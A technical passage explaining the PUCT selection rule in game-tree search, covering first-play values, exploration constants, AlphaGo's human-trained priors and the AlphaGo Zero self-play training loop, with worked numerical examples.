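The formula needs a value for Q(s,a) even when a move is untried and has no results to average. This assumed value is the first-play value. MoGo's first-play urgency had the same purpose, and chess and Go programmers still call the setting FPU. PyTorch's *torchrl.modules.mcts.PUCTScore*, an implementation of the rule, divides zero by zero for an untried move and returns "not a number", so the user has to supply a value. (Its documentation also expands PUCT as "Polynomial Upper Confidence Trees", which is the name of the other algorithm.)

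The first-play value has a large effect. In the three-move example, suppose that an untried move counts as a loss, −1, instead of 0. The search spends its first 12 simulations on A before it tries B. It doesn't try C until simulation 235, when A and B have more than a hundred visits each, so a search of 200 simulations would never reach C. From simulation 235 up to the 800th, the search visits only C, which ends with 566 visits, compared with about 693 when the first-play value is 0.

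The length of the wait follows from the formula. If f is the first-play value and q is the score of the best move tried so far, the search tries a new move once f + c P √N exceeds q, where N is the total. Rearranged, this is

N > ( (q − f) / (c P) )²

When C is first tried, q is about 0.146. With f = −1, c = 1.5 and P = 0.05, the right-hand side, ((q − f)/(cP))², is about 233 parent visits. Because P is squared in the denominator, a move with half the prior needs roughly four times as many parent visits before it is first tried. This delay matters most for moves with very low priors.

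A fixed first-play value also makes the search behave differently depending on who is winning. Adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change which move is best or by how much, but it changes the gap between the tried moves and the assumed value of the untried ones. The table gives the simulation at which the search first tries C. In the last column, the first-play value is the parent's average value minus 0.33.

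| Values of A, B, C | First-play value 0 | First-play value −1 | Parent's average − 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.4, −0.1 (losing) | 4 | 87 | about 50 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 22 | 235 | about 50 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 (winning) | 87 | about 470 | about 50 |

With a first-play value of 0, when the player to move is losing, the tried moves have values below 0, so the search favours untried moves, even those with low priors. *What the FPU?* (2024) describes how a developer noticed this in a program for five in a row, a game in which the player who moves second is at a disadvantage. When the second player was to move, hundreds of moves each received about one visit, which the developer estimated wasted more than 200 simulations out of 400 to 800. In that half of the tree's positions, the search was in effect trying every move once before repeating any, as UCT does.

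The developer then collected about 100,000 positions from self-play and fitted a straight-line formula for what a move's value turns out to be:

Q(s,a) ≈ 0.7 V(s) + 0.4 P(s,a) − 0.2

where V(s) is the network's value for the position. In an even position, a move with a prior close to zero would on average be worth −0.2, which is below the position's own value but nowhere near a loss. If V(s) is −0.5, the estimate is −0.55. An accurate guess need not produce the strongest search, however. A program with a lower first-play value tries fewer unlikely moves, and a few of those are good. The developer didn't test the fitted formula in matches and found that the program played satisfactorily with a first-play value of 0.

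### A loss, a draw or the parent's value

AlphaZero's pseudocode returns 0 for a move without visits, and that 0 means a loss. The pseudocode converts a value v from one player's view to the other's by computing 1 − v, which makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. For a long time outsiders misread the 0 as a draw, and Lc0's primer calls it a draw value. The AlphaGo Zero paper also says that a new move starts with Q = 0, but its network's values run from −1 to 1, so 0 looks like an even game there.

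Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, confirmed the second reading in *Alphazero news* (December 2018), a TalkChess forum thread. He wrote that all values in the search lie between 0 and 1 and that every move starts at 0, the value of a loss. The program uses the scale from −1 to 1 only for training the network. Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, replied that he had first assumed a scale from 0 to 1 but changed it after other people pointed to the papers. Lai was describing AlphaZero, not AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero's search also converted its values, it too treated untried moves as losses, but the paper doesn't mention a conversion.

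The pseudocode's selection function adds the average value stored at the next position, which is from the opponent's viewpoint. A working program has to subtract that average from 1 first, but only for moves that have visits. Subtracting an untried move's 0 would give 1, a certain win, and the search would try every move once.

In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) follow DeepMind in counting untried moves as losses, which are −1 on their scale. Their program, CrazyAra, plays chess and crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board.

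Lc0 values an untried move at the parent's average value minus an amount that depends on the combined prior of the moves already tried. According to its primer, untried moves have lower priors than the tried ones and are probably worse, and this becomes more true as the search goes further down the list. Lc0's *Engine parameters* page gives 0.33 as the default for this reduction. The last column of the table suggests that tying the value to the parent makes the search equally wide in winning and losing positions. In an even position, it also places Lc0 between the two fixed choices.

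KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also starts with the parent's value and adjusts it, according to *What the FPU?*. It has a separate setting for the root, and the documentation for KataGo's *Analysis Engine* recommends setting the maximum reduction there to 0 for users who want the program to try a greater variety of moves. This may well suit people studying a game, who often want to know about several candidate moves.

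### How visits grow in a long search

Once the search has tried every move in the example, the scores stay close together because the move with the highest score gets the next visit, and that visit lowers its score. This balance determines how many visits a bad move receives in the long run.

Suppose the values are fixed and the best move has most of the N visits. Its bonus is then about c P*/√N, where P* is its prior, and this shrinks toward zero. A move that is worse by Δ gets a visit only when its own bonus makes up the difference, which means that c P √N / (1 + N(s,a)) must be about Δ. For a large total this gives

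N(s,a) ≈ c P(s,a) √N / Δ

For A, which is 0.4 worse than C, the estimate at 100 visits is 1.5 × 0.70 × 10 / 0.4 = 26, and for B it is 12.5. The actual counts were 25 and 11. A bad move's visits keep increasing forever, but its share of the total is c P / (Δ √N), which falls toward zero and halves each time the number of simulations quadruples.

Under UCB1, a bad move's visits grow with the logarithm of N, so its share of visits eventually falls faster than under PUCT. The next table compares the two rules on the same three moves. UCB1's bonus is doubled because the values here span 2 units instead of 1, and the larger figures come from solving for the balance point.

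| Total visits | PUCT: visits to A, B, C | UCB1: visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25, 11, 64 | 23, 27, 50 |
| 10,000 | 261, 124, 9,615 | 308, 486, 9,206 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620, 1,250, 996,130 | 656, 1,146, 998,198 |

After 10,000 visits, PUCT has given the two bad moves fewer than half as many simulations as UCB1 has, even though its prior favours the wrong move. After a million visits, it has given them about twice as many as UCB1, though both rules have given C more than 99% of the visits. UCB1 must also try every move once, which takes only three simulations here but would take many more in a typical Go position.

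The estimate also limits the total loss from bad moves. Each visit to a bad move loses Δ, so all visits to that move lose about c P √N. The priors sum to 1, so all the bad moves together lose at most about c √N, however many there are. Rosin removed the number of arms from PUCB's regret bound in a similar way. The argument here assumes that every simulation through a move returns the same value and that the search has already tried the best move. Inside a real tree the values vary, and a misleading early average can delay visits to a good move until N has grown.

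The same balance between bonus and value is what later researchers used to interpret the visit counts as the solution of an optimisation problem.

### Raising and lowering the constant

Lc0's parameter list describes a higher constant as giving a wider search and a lower one as giving a deeper search. The three-move example, with a first-play value of 0, shows what this involves:

| Exploration constant | C first tried at simulation | C's visits after 100 simulations |
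|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 64 |
| 3 | 20 | about 33 |

Doubling the constant from 1.5 to 3 brings C's first visit forward by only two simulations. The main effect comes afterwards, when C's advantage of 0.4 is weighed against bonuses twice as large. With the constant at 3, A has about 46 visits and is still the most-visited move. A very large constant would split the visits 70, 25 and 5, matching the priors. A "wider" search is therefore one that follows the network's probabilities more closely, and it can still be narrow if the network gives most of the probability to one move. A constant of 0 would leave the search on A forever, since A's value equals the first-play value and ties go to the higher prior.

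The constant affects search depth because the search repeats this choice at every level. If the best move gets a share r of the visits at each position, a position d moves down the main line gets about r^d of the simulations. With 800 simulations and the shares in the table, the main line reaches a depth of about 23 moves at the lowest constant, 15 at the middle one and 6 at the highest. These depths are rough because real shares change with the number of visits. A low constant is useful if the action values are reliable and one long line decides the game, but it can send nearly all the simulations down a line that doesn't work if the early values are misleading.

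A program can widen its search by flattening the priors, without changing c. Lc0 does this with a policy temperature, whose listed default is 1.36. It raises each probability to the power 1/1.36 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for moves A, B and C become 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09, so C's bonus rises by almost four fifths and A's falls. Raising c would instead multiply every bonus by the same factor.

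### AlphaZero's growing constant

In AlphaZero, DeepMind replaced the fixed constant with one that increases slowly with the number of visits to the position:

C(s) = log( (1 + N(s) + 19652) / 19652 ) + 1.25

The logarithm is natural. C(s) is 1.29 at 800 visits, the number of simulations AlphaZero ran for each move in training, and 3.06 at 100,000 visits. It doubles from its starting value at about 49,000 visits, so it was practically constant in training, and it varied even less below the root, where positions have fewer visits. Lai wrote in the forum thread that the same settings applied in match play, where searches are far longer.

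Growth in C(s) partly offsets the decline in inferior moves' share of visits. By the estimate above, a bad move at a position with 100,000 visits gets about 2.4 times as many visits as it would with a fixed constant of 1.25. Its share still tends to zero, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than √N. The growth in C(s) gives a long search more protection against an early mistake but makes the search somewhat shallower. It is hard to tell from what DeepMind released whether this makes the program stronger. Straka (2024) notes in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, lecture slides from Charles University in Prague, that DeepMind published no experiments supporting the two numbers in C(s).

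A constant only means something together with the scale of the values. Moving from a scale of 0 to 1 to one of −1 to 1 doubles every difference in Q, so the bonus has to double as well if the search is to make the same choices. AlphaZero's 1.25 corresponds to 2.5 on the wider scale, and its logarithm needs a factor of 2. Czech and colleagues doubled the 1.25 but left the logarithm as it was. Lc0 has a separate multiplier for the growth. As Jupiter (2018) reported in *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1*, the defaults in that version were a starting value of 3, the same 19652 and a multiplier of 2. The parameter page now lists 1.75, 38739 and 3.89. Put on the scale from −1 to 1, the constants are:

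| Program | At 800 visits | At 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2.58 | 6.11 |
| CrazyAra | 2.54 | 4.31 |
| Lc0 v0.19.1 (2018) | 3.08 | 6.61 |
| Lc0, later defaults | 1.83 | 6.71 |

Lc0's later defaults make short searches more selective than AlphaZero's and long searches slightly less selective. The comparison is not exact, because Lc0 also flattens its priors and gives untried moves a higher value than AlphaZero does in most positions. These settings all affect how soon the search tries an unlikely move, so a value of c that works well in one program can work poorly in another.

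## AlphaGo in 2016: a prior learned from human games

PUCT can only favour the moves that its policy network rates highly, whatever exploration constant and first-play value a program uses. In the first AlphaGo, that network learned by imitating human players. DeepMind published the design in January 2016, three months after the program beat Fan Hui.

### Learning to predict human moves

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had already tried the idea in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and all four authors later worked on AlphaGo. They trained a 12-layer network on games from the KGS server, and it predicted 55.2% of the human moves in games not used in training. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6-dan amateur, predicted about 52% on a sample of the same positions. On a board with 361 points, the human's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94%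 of the time.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo a 13-layer network and trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The input describes each point of the board with 48 numbers that encode features such as the stone's colour, how many turns ago it was played and the number of empty points next to its group. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it, so later layers respond to larger areas of the board. The final layer produces the raw scores for the softmax formula.

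Training took 340 million steps over three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). At each step, the program drew 16 positions at random and adjusted the weights to raise log P(s,a) for the moves the humans had played. This raises the score of the human's move in proportion to 1 − P and lowers every other move's score in proportion to its own P. Over many games, these changes cancel out when P matches how often people play the move in similar positions. The prior therefore estimates how likely a strong amateur is to play a move, which is not quite the same as the chance that the move is best.

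The network predicted 57.0% of the moves in a held-out test set. Silver and colleagues compared this with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group, but DeepMind's own 2014 network was much closer to 57.0%. The version that played the matches was smaller and faster, and it predicted 55.4% of the moves.

Move-prediction accuracy is a crude measure of playing strength in Go, because a routine reply counts as much as the move that decides the game. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, a Facebook program whose network was trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. Its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than that of Maddison's network. But without search, the best version of Darkforest won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program running 100,000 simulations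 per move, while Maddison's network had won 11%.

Some human moves also come from reading ahead, and a network that only recognises patterns tends to miss them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that in chess and Go, with suitable settings, a search guided by a network trained on human games can predict human moves better than the network alone.

### A stronger player that made a worse prior

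AlphaGo's designers next trained a copy of the network to win games instead of imitating people, a method called reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games the program changed the weights ρ, for every move a that the copy had played in a position s, by an amount proportional to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the copy's probability for the move and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less so. After 1.28 million games, which took one day, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search.

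Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitation network than with priors from the reinforcement learning network, even though the latter was the stronger player. They write that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

PUCT makes the presumption plausible. If one move wins slightly more often than another, the reinforcement learning updates keep shifting probability towards it, since nothing in them rewards leaving any on the second choice. Suppose imitation gives that second choice a prior of 0.3 and reinforcement learning cuts it to 0.01. All else equal, the search then needs 900 times as many visits to the position before it first tries the move. A program that plays without searching loses little from the lower probability, because it plays its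 most probable move anyway.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) make a related point in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* about Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They argue that a network that guides a search has to rate even the moves its teacher never plays, because later searches will rely on all of its ratings.

The 80% win rate against the imitation network may be partly due to the reinforcement-learning network's more concentrated move probabilities. The reinforcement-learning network sampled its moves from those probabilities. If the imitation network did the same, its broader spread would sometimes have made it play its fourth or fifth choice. The AlphaGo paper gives no win rate for the two networks as priors. It also reports no test with the stronger network's probabilities flattened, which could have shown whether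 diversity was why the imitation network worked better as a prior.

AlphaGo used the reinforcement-learning network to train the value network rather than as the search prior. Successive positions in a game differ by a stone or so but share a result, and a value network trained on complete KGS games memorised the outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training on single positions from 30 million self-play games brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A value network based on games played by the stronger reinforcement-learning network also worked better in the search than one based on the imitation network's games.

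### One position's path through the search

On a single machine, AlphaGo ran 40 search threads on 48 processors, with 8 GPUs for the networks. One thread can play about 1,000 fast games a second from an empty board, so 40 threads can play up to 40,000. The match version of the policy network takes 4.8 milliseconds per position (the paper's round figure of 3 milliseconds is closer to the time for a smaller network), so the two GPUs assigned to it can evaluate about 400 positions a second. The search reaches far more positions than that, so it can run the network on only some of them.

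Suppose a simulation arrives for the first time at some position X. The program sends X to the value network, which evaluates it once. Meanwhile the thread plays the game out to the end with the rollout policy, a fast pattern-based model that predicts only 24.2% of human moves. Later simulations that reach X play further games from there. The move leading to X then has the action value

Q(s,a) = (1 − λ) W_v / N_v + λ W_r / N_r

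where W_v is the sum of the N_v value-network evaluations made below the move, W_r the sum of the N_r rollout results, and λ = 0.5. If 22 of the first 40 rollouts win and 18 lose, their average is 0.10. If the value network gives 0.30, Q is 0.20. The single network evaluation here weighs as much as all 40 rollouts.

Once a position has more than 40 visits, AlphaGo adds it to the search tree and immediately needs prior probabilities for its moves. The policy network takes at least a few milliseconds to compute them, so AlphaGo starts with placeholders from a fast "tree policy". This policy is similar to the rollout policy but uses more features, about 142,000 in total according to the list in Silver and colleagues. When the network's probabilities arrive, they replace the placeholders, and AlphaGo keeps the visit counts it has already recorded. It adjusts the threshold of 40 during the search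 so that new positions don't join the queue faster than the GPUs can evaluate them.

Maddison and colleagues' program kept searching while it waited for its network's output, whereas Darkforest waits for the output before it expands a position. With 1,000 rollouts a move, Darkforest beat its own network playing without search in 84.8% of games. Maddison's program had a similar win rate against its own network, 86.7%, with 100,000 rollouts a move. Tian and Zhu caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because search helps less when the network is already strong.

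The search chooses among X's moves by PUCT, using the number of rollouts as the visit count and an exploration constant of 5. This constant is twice AlphaZero's starting value when both are expressed for a value scale from −1 to 1.

AlphaGo also adjusts the network's probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67, but it is not entirely clear from the paper whether this sharpens or flattens them. By the usual definition, a temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02. But in the paper's notation for the adjusted policy, 0.67 is a superscript. Read as a power, it flattens the same priors to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The second reading makes the least likely move's bonus about six times as large, and it would also fit the designers' belief that a diverse prior helps.

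Darkforest instead keeps only its network's top-ranked moves, up to a fixed number or a combined probability of 0.8, and runs plain UCT on them without priors. Cutting this list from 20 moves to 3 raised its strongest version's win rate against Pachi from 95.2% to 99.2%. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that the list sometimes omits the one move that saves a group of stones, and the search then cannot find it. PUCT leaves such a move in the tree with a small bonus.

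### Forty threads in one tree

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo uses virtual loss to keep parallel simulations from all following the same path, a failure that *Watch the Unobserved* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls a collapse of exploration. While a simulation is pending, AlphaGo counts each move on its path as having lost three additional rollouts.

When a move has had 10 rollouts and averages 0.4 with both the value network and the rollouts, the penalty cuts its rollout average to 0.08 and its action value to 0.24. It also raises the divisor in the move's bonus from 11 to 14. The next thread will therefore probably choose a different move. After 1,000 rollouts, one pending simulation lowers the rollout average by only 0.004, so several threads can follow a well-explored line together. If all 40 do so, the average drops from 0.40 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues object that such a penalty can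 drive threads away from a move even when the search has identified it as best with high confidence. Their alternative, like Lc0's, counts the pending visit without adding a loss.

Nobody seems to know who invented virtual loss. In *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020), Yang, Aasawat and Yoshizoe report that they found it in a 2008 paper by Chaslot and colleagues and asked Coulom, who said he hadn't invented it. They also point out that the AlphaGo paper describes virtual loss under the backup step, which suggests that the program applies the penalty after the simulation, too late to be useful.

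Virtual loss is still a standard baseline. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) criticises it because threads can still reach the same leaf, where a second evaluation by a deterministic network adds a visit but no information. This mattered less in AlphaGo because its rollouts vary. Oren and colleagues draw each path at random from a policy that combines the priors with the values found so far, and adjust the averages for duplicates. Their method matched or beat virtual loss across their benchmarks, which included chess and full-sized Go.

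Virtual loss let AlphaGo make good use of parallel hardware. With 8 GPUs and 2 seconds per move, its rating rose from 2,203 with one thread to 2,564 with four and 2,890 with forty.

At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can inflate a move's average value more easily than its visit count. If the most-visited move and the move with the highest action value differ, it searches longer. It keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move for its next turn and, in matches, continues searching while the opponent thinks. It resigns when the highest action value is below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

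### Accuracy against speed

A better policy network can make the program weaker if the network is too slow. Silver and colleagues tested several networks against the match network, first by having each network play its most probable move and then by using each as the prior in AlphaGo's search. Larger networks have more filters, which are the pattern detectors in each layer. Rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent position, so a program can also average the network's outputs over up to eight orientations.

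| Filters | Orientations averaged | Moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 (match network) | 1 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 | 2 | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 | 4 | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 ms |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

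The network with the headline accuracy of 57.0% is in the last row. It won 69% of its games without search but only 5% with it, because each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds instead of the match network's 4.8. Averaging over the eight orientations added little to its strength, since the same network won 67% with a single orientation. A GPU can evaluate about 18 positions a second with this network, compared with 208 for the match network, so the program has to wait longer before expanding a position or rely on placeholder priors for longer. In play, AlphaGo picks one of the eight orientations at random for each evaluation. The search then averages the value network's outputs over orientations without extra computation, but each position's prior comes from a single orientation.

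The smallest network lost nearly two thirds of its games without search but won slightly more than half with search. The table gives no game counts, so the differences between 50%, 53% and 55% may be due to chance.

Other networks in the same test ran at the match network's speed, so they show the effect of the prior's quality alone. One had the same number of filters, but its input included only the stones on the board, without liberties or move history. It predicted 47.6% of moves and won 15% of games with search. At equal speed, a drop of eight percentage points in accuracy lowered playing strength by about 300 Elo.

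In Hex on a 9×9 board, Anthony and colleagues found that adding a policy network to the selection rule halved the speed of their search, but at 10,000 simulations a move the program beat the version without the network in 97% of games. Doubling the simulations of the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

### What each component was worth

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo that used different combinations of the policy network, the value network and rollouts. Each version had 5 seconds a move on a single machine. Versions without the policy network kept the tree policy's placeholder priors throughout.

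| Leaf evaluation | Policy network's priors | Tree policy's priors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 | 522 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 | 959 |

The policy network playing without any search rated 1,517. Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, rated 1,929 on the same scale.

The policy network's priors raised AlphaGo's rating by 522 to 959 Elo points, depending on how the program evaluated leaves. In the full program they added about three and a half amateur dan ranks, at roughly 230 points per rank. Removing the rollouts from the full program lowered its rating by 713 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. With only the tree policy's priors and rollouts, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program and rated slightly below its policy network playing without search.

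The tree policy prior was also learned from human moves, so the 813 points measure what a deep network adds over a large pattern model. A search that gave every move the same prior would presumably have done even worse.

The hardware also varied slightly. The full program ran the policy network on two GPUs and the value network on six, but when the designers removed one network, the other got all eight. This probably favours the reduced versions a little, but the effect on the 813 points should be small, because doubling the full program's GPUs from four to eight added only 40.

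Many of the pairings involved few games or very one-sided results. The full program won every game against the version with the tree policy's priors, with a 95% interval of 96% to 100%, which fits any gap above about 550 points. The 813-point gap therefore depends on results against other opponents, and these don't always agree. The version with both kinds of leaf evaluation and the tree policy's priors was rated 560 points above the bare policy network, which implies a 96% win rate, but it won only 52% of their games, with an interval of 35% to 67%. Yet against Crazy Stone, the same version won 80% of its games and the bare network won only 8%. A single rating per player can't represent this pattern, so differences of about a hundred points in the table deserve little weight.

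### The match against Fan Hui

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four free stones at the start, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. DeepMind used a version spread over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, to play Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion. This version was rated 3,140 and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

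AlphaGo and Fan Hui played five formal and five informal games, two a day, from 5 to 9 October 2015, under conditions Fan Hui had chosen. In the informal games, each side had only three 30-second periods for thinking, and Fan Hui won two of the five. In the formal games, each side also had an hour of main time, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only these games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the match 5–0, taking the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation.

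## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: training the prior on the search's own visits

The 2016 AlphaGo had two policy networks, and its search worked better with priors from the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, has a single network and learns without human games. It trains the network to predict how its own search will divide its visits among the moves. The search uses these predictions as priors, so better predictions usually improve the search, which then produces better training targets for the next round.

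### The training loop

The network sees the stones on the board in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to move. It has two outputs, a probability p(a) for each move and a value v for the position. Its weights start at random, so the first priors and values contain no knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues then run this cycle:

1. Search. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, with p as the prior in PUCT.
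2. Record. It converts the root's visit counts into the search policy π. A move with 1,024 of the 1,600 visits gets 0.64.
3. Play. It picks a move from π and searches again for the other side, until the game ends. Every position then receives the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Train. It draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z.
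5. Replace. The new network guides the next games.

The program resigns hopeless games to save time. It plays out 10% of its games regardless, to check that fewer than 5% of those it would have resigned were winnable.

The rules of Go, which determine who has won a finished game, are the only outside information in this loop. The results train the value output, and the values direct the search's visits towards moves that lead to won positions. This is why π is usually a stronger policy than p.

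### The loss, and one update with numbers

Training reduces a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) + 0.0001 ‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error of the value output. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The sum over moves is the cross-entropy between π and p, which is smallest when p equals π. The last term sums the squares of all the weights θ, which discourages large weights and so limits overfitting.

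In the three-move search worked through earlier, A, B and C had priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and 100 simulations gave them 25, 11 and 64 visits. Training therefore pulls C's prior from 0.05 towards 0.64. The cross-entropy starts at

−(0.25 ln 0.70 + 0.11 ln 0.25 + 0.64 ln 0.05) = 2.16

and can fall no lower than 0.87. C accounts for 1.92 of the 2.16, because the loss is heaviest where the network gave a low probability to a move that the search visited often.

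The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's raw score is p(a) − π(a). That is 0.45 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.59 for C, so a step of size 1 taken directly on the scores lowers A's by 0.45, lowers B's by 0.14 and raises C's by 0.59. The softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities:

| Move | Prior | Search policy | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
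| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

B's probability rises at first, although its target is lower, because A's falls so far. In the real program, each training step averages over 2,048 positions and changes weights that all positions share. A step therefore moves one position's probabilities much less than in the table, but it also moves those of similar positions, including positions that no search has reached yet.

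If the network matched π exactly and the moves' values stayed the same, the next search would give C about 89 of its 100 visits, and training would pull the prior further toward C. If all three moves had the same value, the visits would roughly follow the priors, and training would leave the priors alone. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, reports informal tests in which having visits follow the priors when values are equal seemed important for the prior to settle. Other selection formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches.

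The loop can also train the network to avoid the best move. In the example, C is the best move, but the search doesn't try it until the 22nd simulation. A search that stopped after 21 would return visit shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and training on them would push C's prior from 0.05 towards zero. Wu notes that a short search seldom strays far from the prior, so the policy barely improves. Value training, however, benefits from many quick games, because a game of 250 moves yields 250 search policies but only one result. KataGo compromises by giving a quarter of its moves a full search, of 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later, and the rest only 100 to 200. It trains only on the positions with full searches.

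### Policy iteration and Expert Iteration

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, a procedure from the 1960s that alternates two steps. The evaluation step computes how good each position is if play continues under the current policy. The improvement step then changes the policy to pick the move with the best evaluation in every position. In a small one-player problem, where a computer can do both steps exactly, no round makes the policy worse, and the procedure eventually reaches the best possible policy.

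In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, and the results of self-play games that use the search evaluate it. Training then fits a network to both, but the network cannot reproduce them exactly. Each of these steps introduces error, so improvement is no longer guaranteed, and Silver and colleagues added a check. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass by luck about 2% of the time.

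Anthony and colleagues arrived at the same loop independently while working on Hex, and called it Expert Iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is the apprentice, which learns to imitate the search and then guides later searches. Their first version, which had only a policy network, came out after DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before the paper appeared.

They also tested what the apprentice should imitate. One network learned to predict only the move that the search chose, and another learned the whole distribution of visits. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visits was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Visit counts record how close a decision was. If the search splits its visits 51 to 49, training on the chosen move counts the second move as a mistake, while training on visits penalizes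 the network only slightly for preferring it.

Training on visits, unlike the reinforcement learning used in 2016, keeps some probability on every move that the search examined. This may be why self-play produced a good prior in AlphaGo Zero after producing a poor one in 2016. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but Anthony and colleagues found that Expert Iteration trained stronger Hex networks than the 2016 method for the same number of network evaluations.

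Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. A later version of MoHex, which they could not obtain for testing, was about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on a larger board. They did not use a check like AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match because it would have required too much computation, and they did not find one necessary. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training took about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

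### Why the loop needs forced variety

Anthony and colleagues kept UCT's exploration bonus when they added one based on the prior, so their search tried every root move at least once. But PUCT can leave a move unvisited. That move's share of π is then zero, so training lowers its prior and the next search is even less likely to visit it. A program that always played its top choice would also tend to repeat the same few games. AlphaGo Zero therefore randomises both the moves it plays and the priors at the root.

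To choose a move, it uses the formula

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, so the program in the example would play A a quarter of the time even though C is better. At τ = 0.5 the counts are in effect squared, and the probabilities become 0.13, 0.02 and 0.85. As τ approaches 0, the program always plays C. AlphaGo Zero sets τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game and then plays the most-visited move. If the top move had 64% of the visits every time, a game would follow the top choice through all 30 moves about once in 650,000 games.

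Read literally, the AlphaGo Zero paper also applies the temperature to the training target. After move 30, the target would put all its weight on one move, like the weaker chosen-move target in Hex. Erenon's copy of AlphaZero's pseudocode avoids this problem by storing the plain visit shares for every position.

The randomness in the priors comes from a mixture. Before each self-play search, the program sets the root's priors to

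P(s,a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

where η is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. A Dirichlet distribution generates numbers that are positive and sum to 1, and a parameter this small makes them extremely uneven. Of the 362 moves on an empty board, counting the pass, about two will typically get more than 0.1 and about 19 more than 0.01, while most get practically nothing. Each search draws a new set.

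If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, the move's share of the noise is less than one in a hundred billion in more than half of all searches, so its prior falls by a quarter, to 0.00075. Occasionally the move gets a much larger share, which raises its prior. The table gives waiting times from the formula for untried moves, assuming an exploration constant of 1.5 and a best tried move that scores 0.2 above the first-play value.

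| Share of the noise | Chance of at least this much | Resulting prior | Root visits before the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0 | – | 0.00075 | 31,600 |
| 0.01 | 5.3% | 0.00325 | 1,680 |
| 0.04 | 2.0% | 0.01075 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.02575 | 27 |

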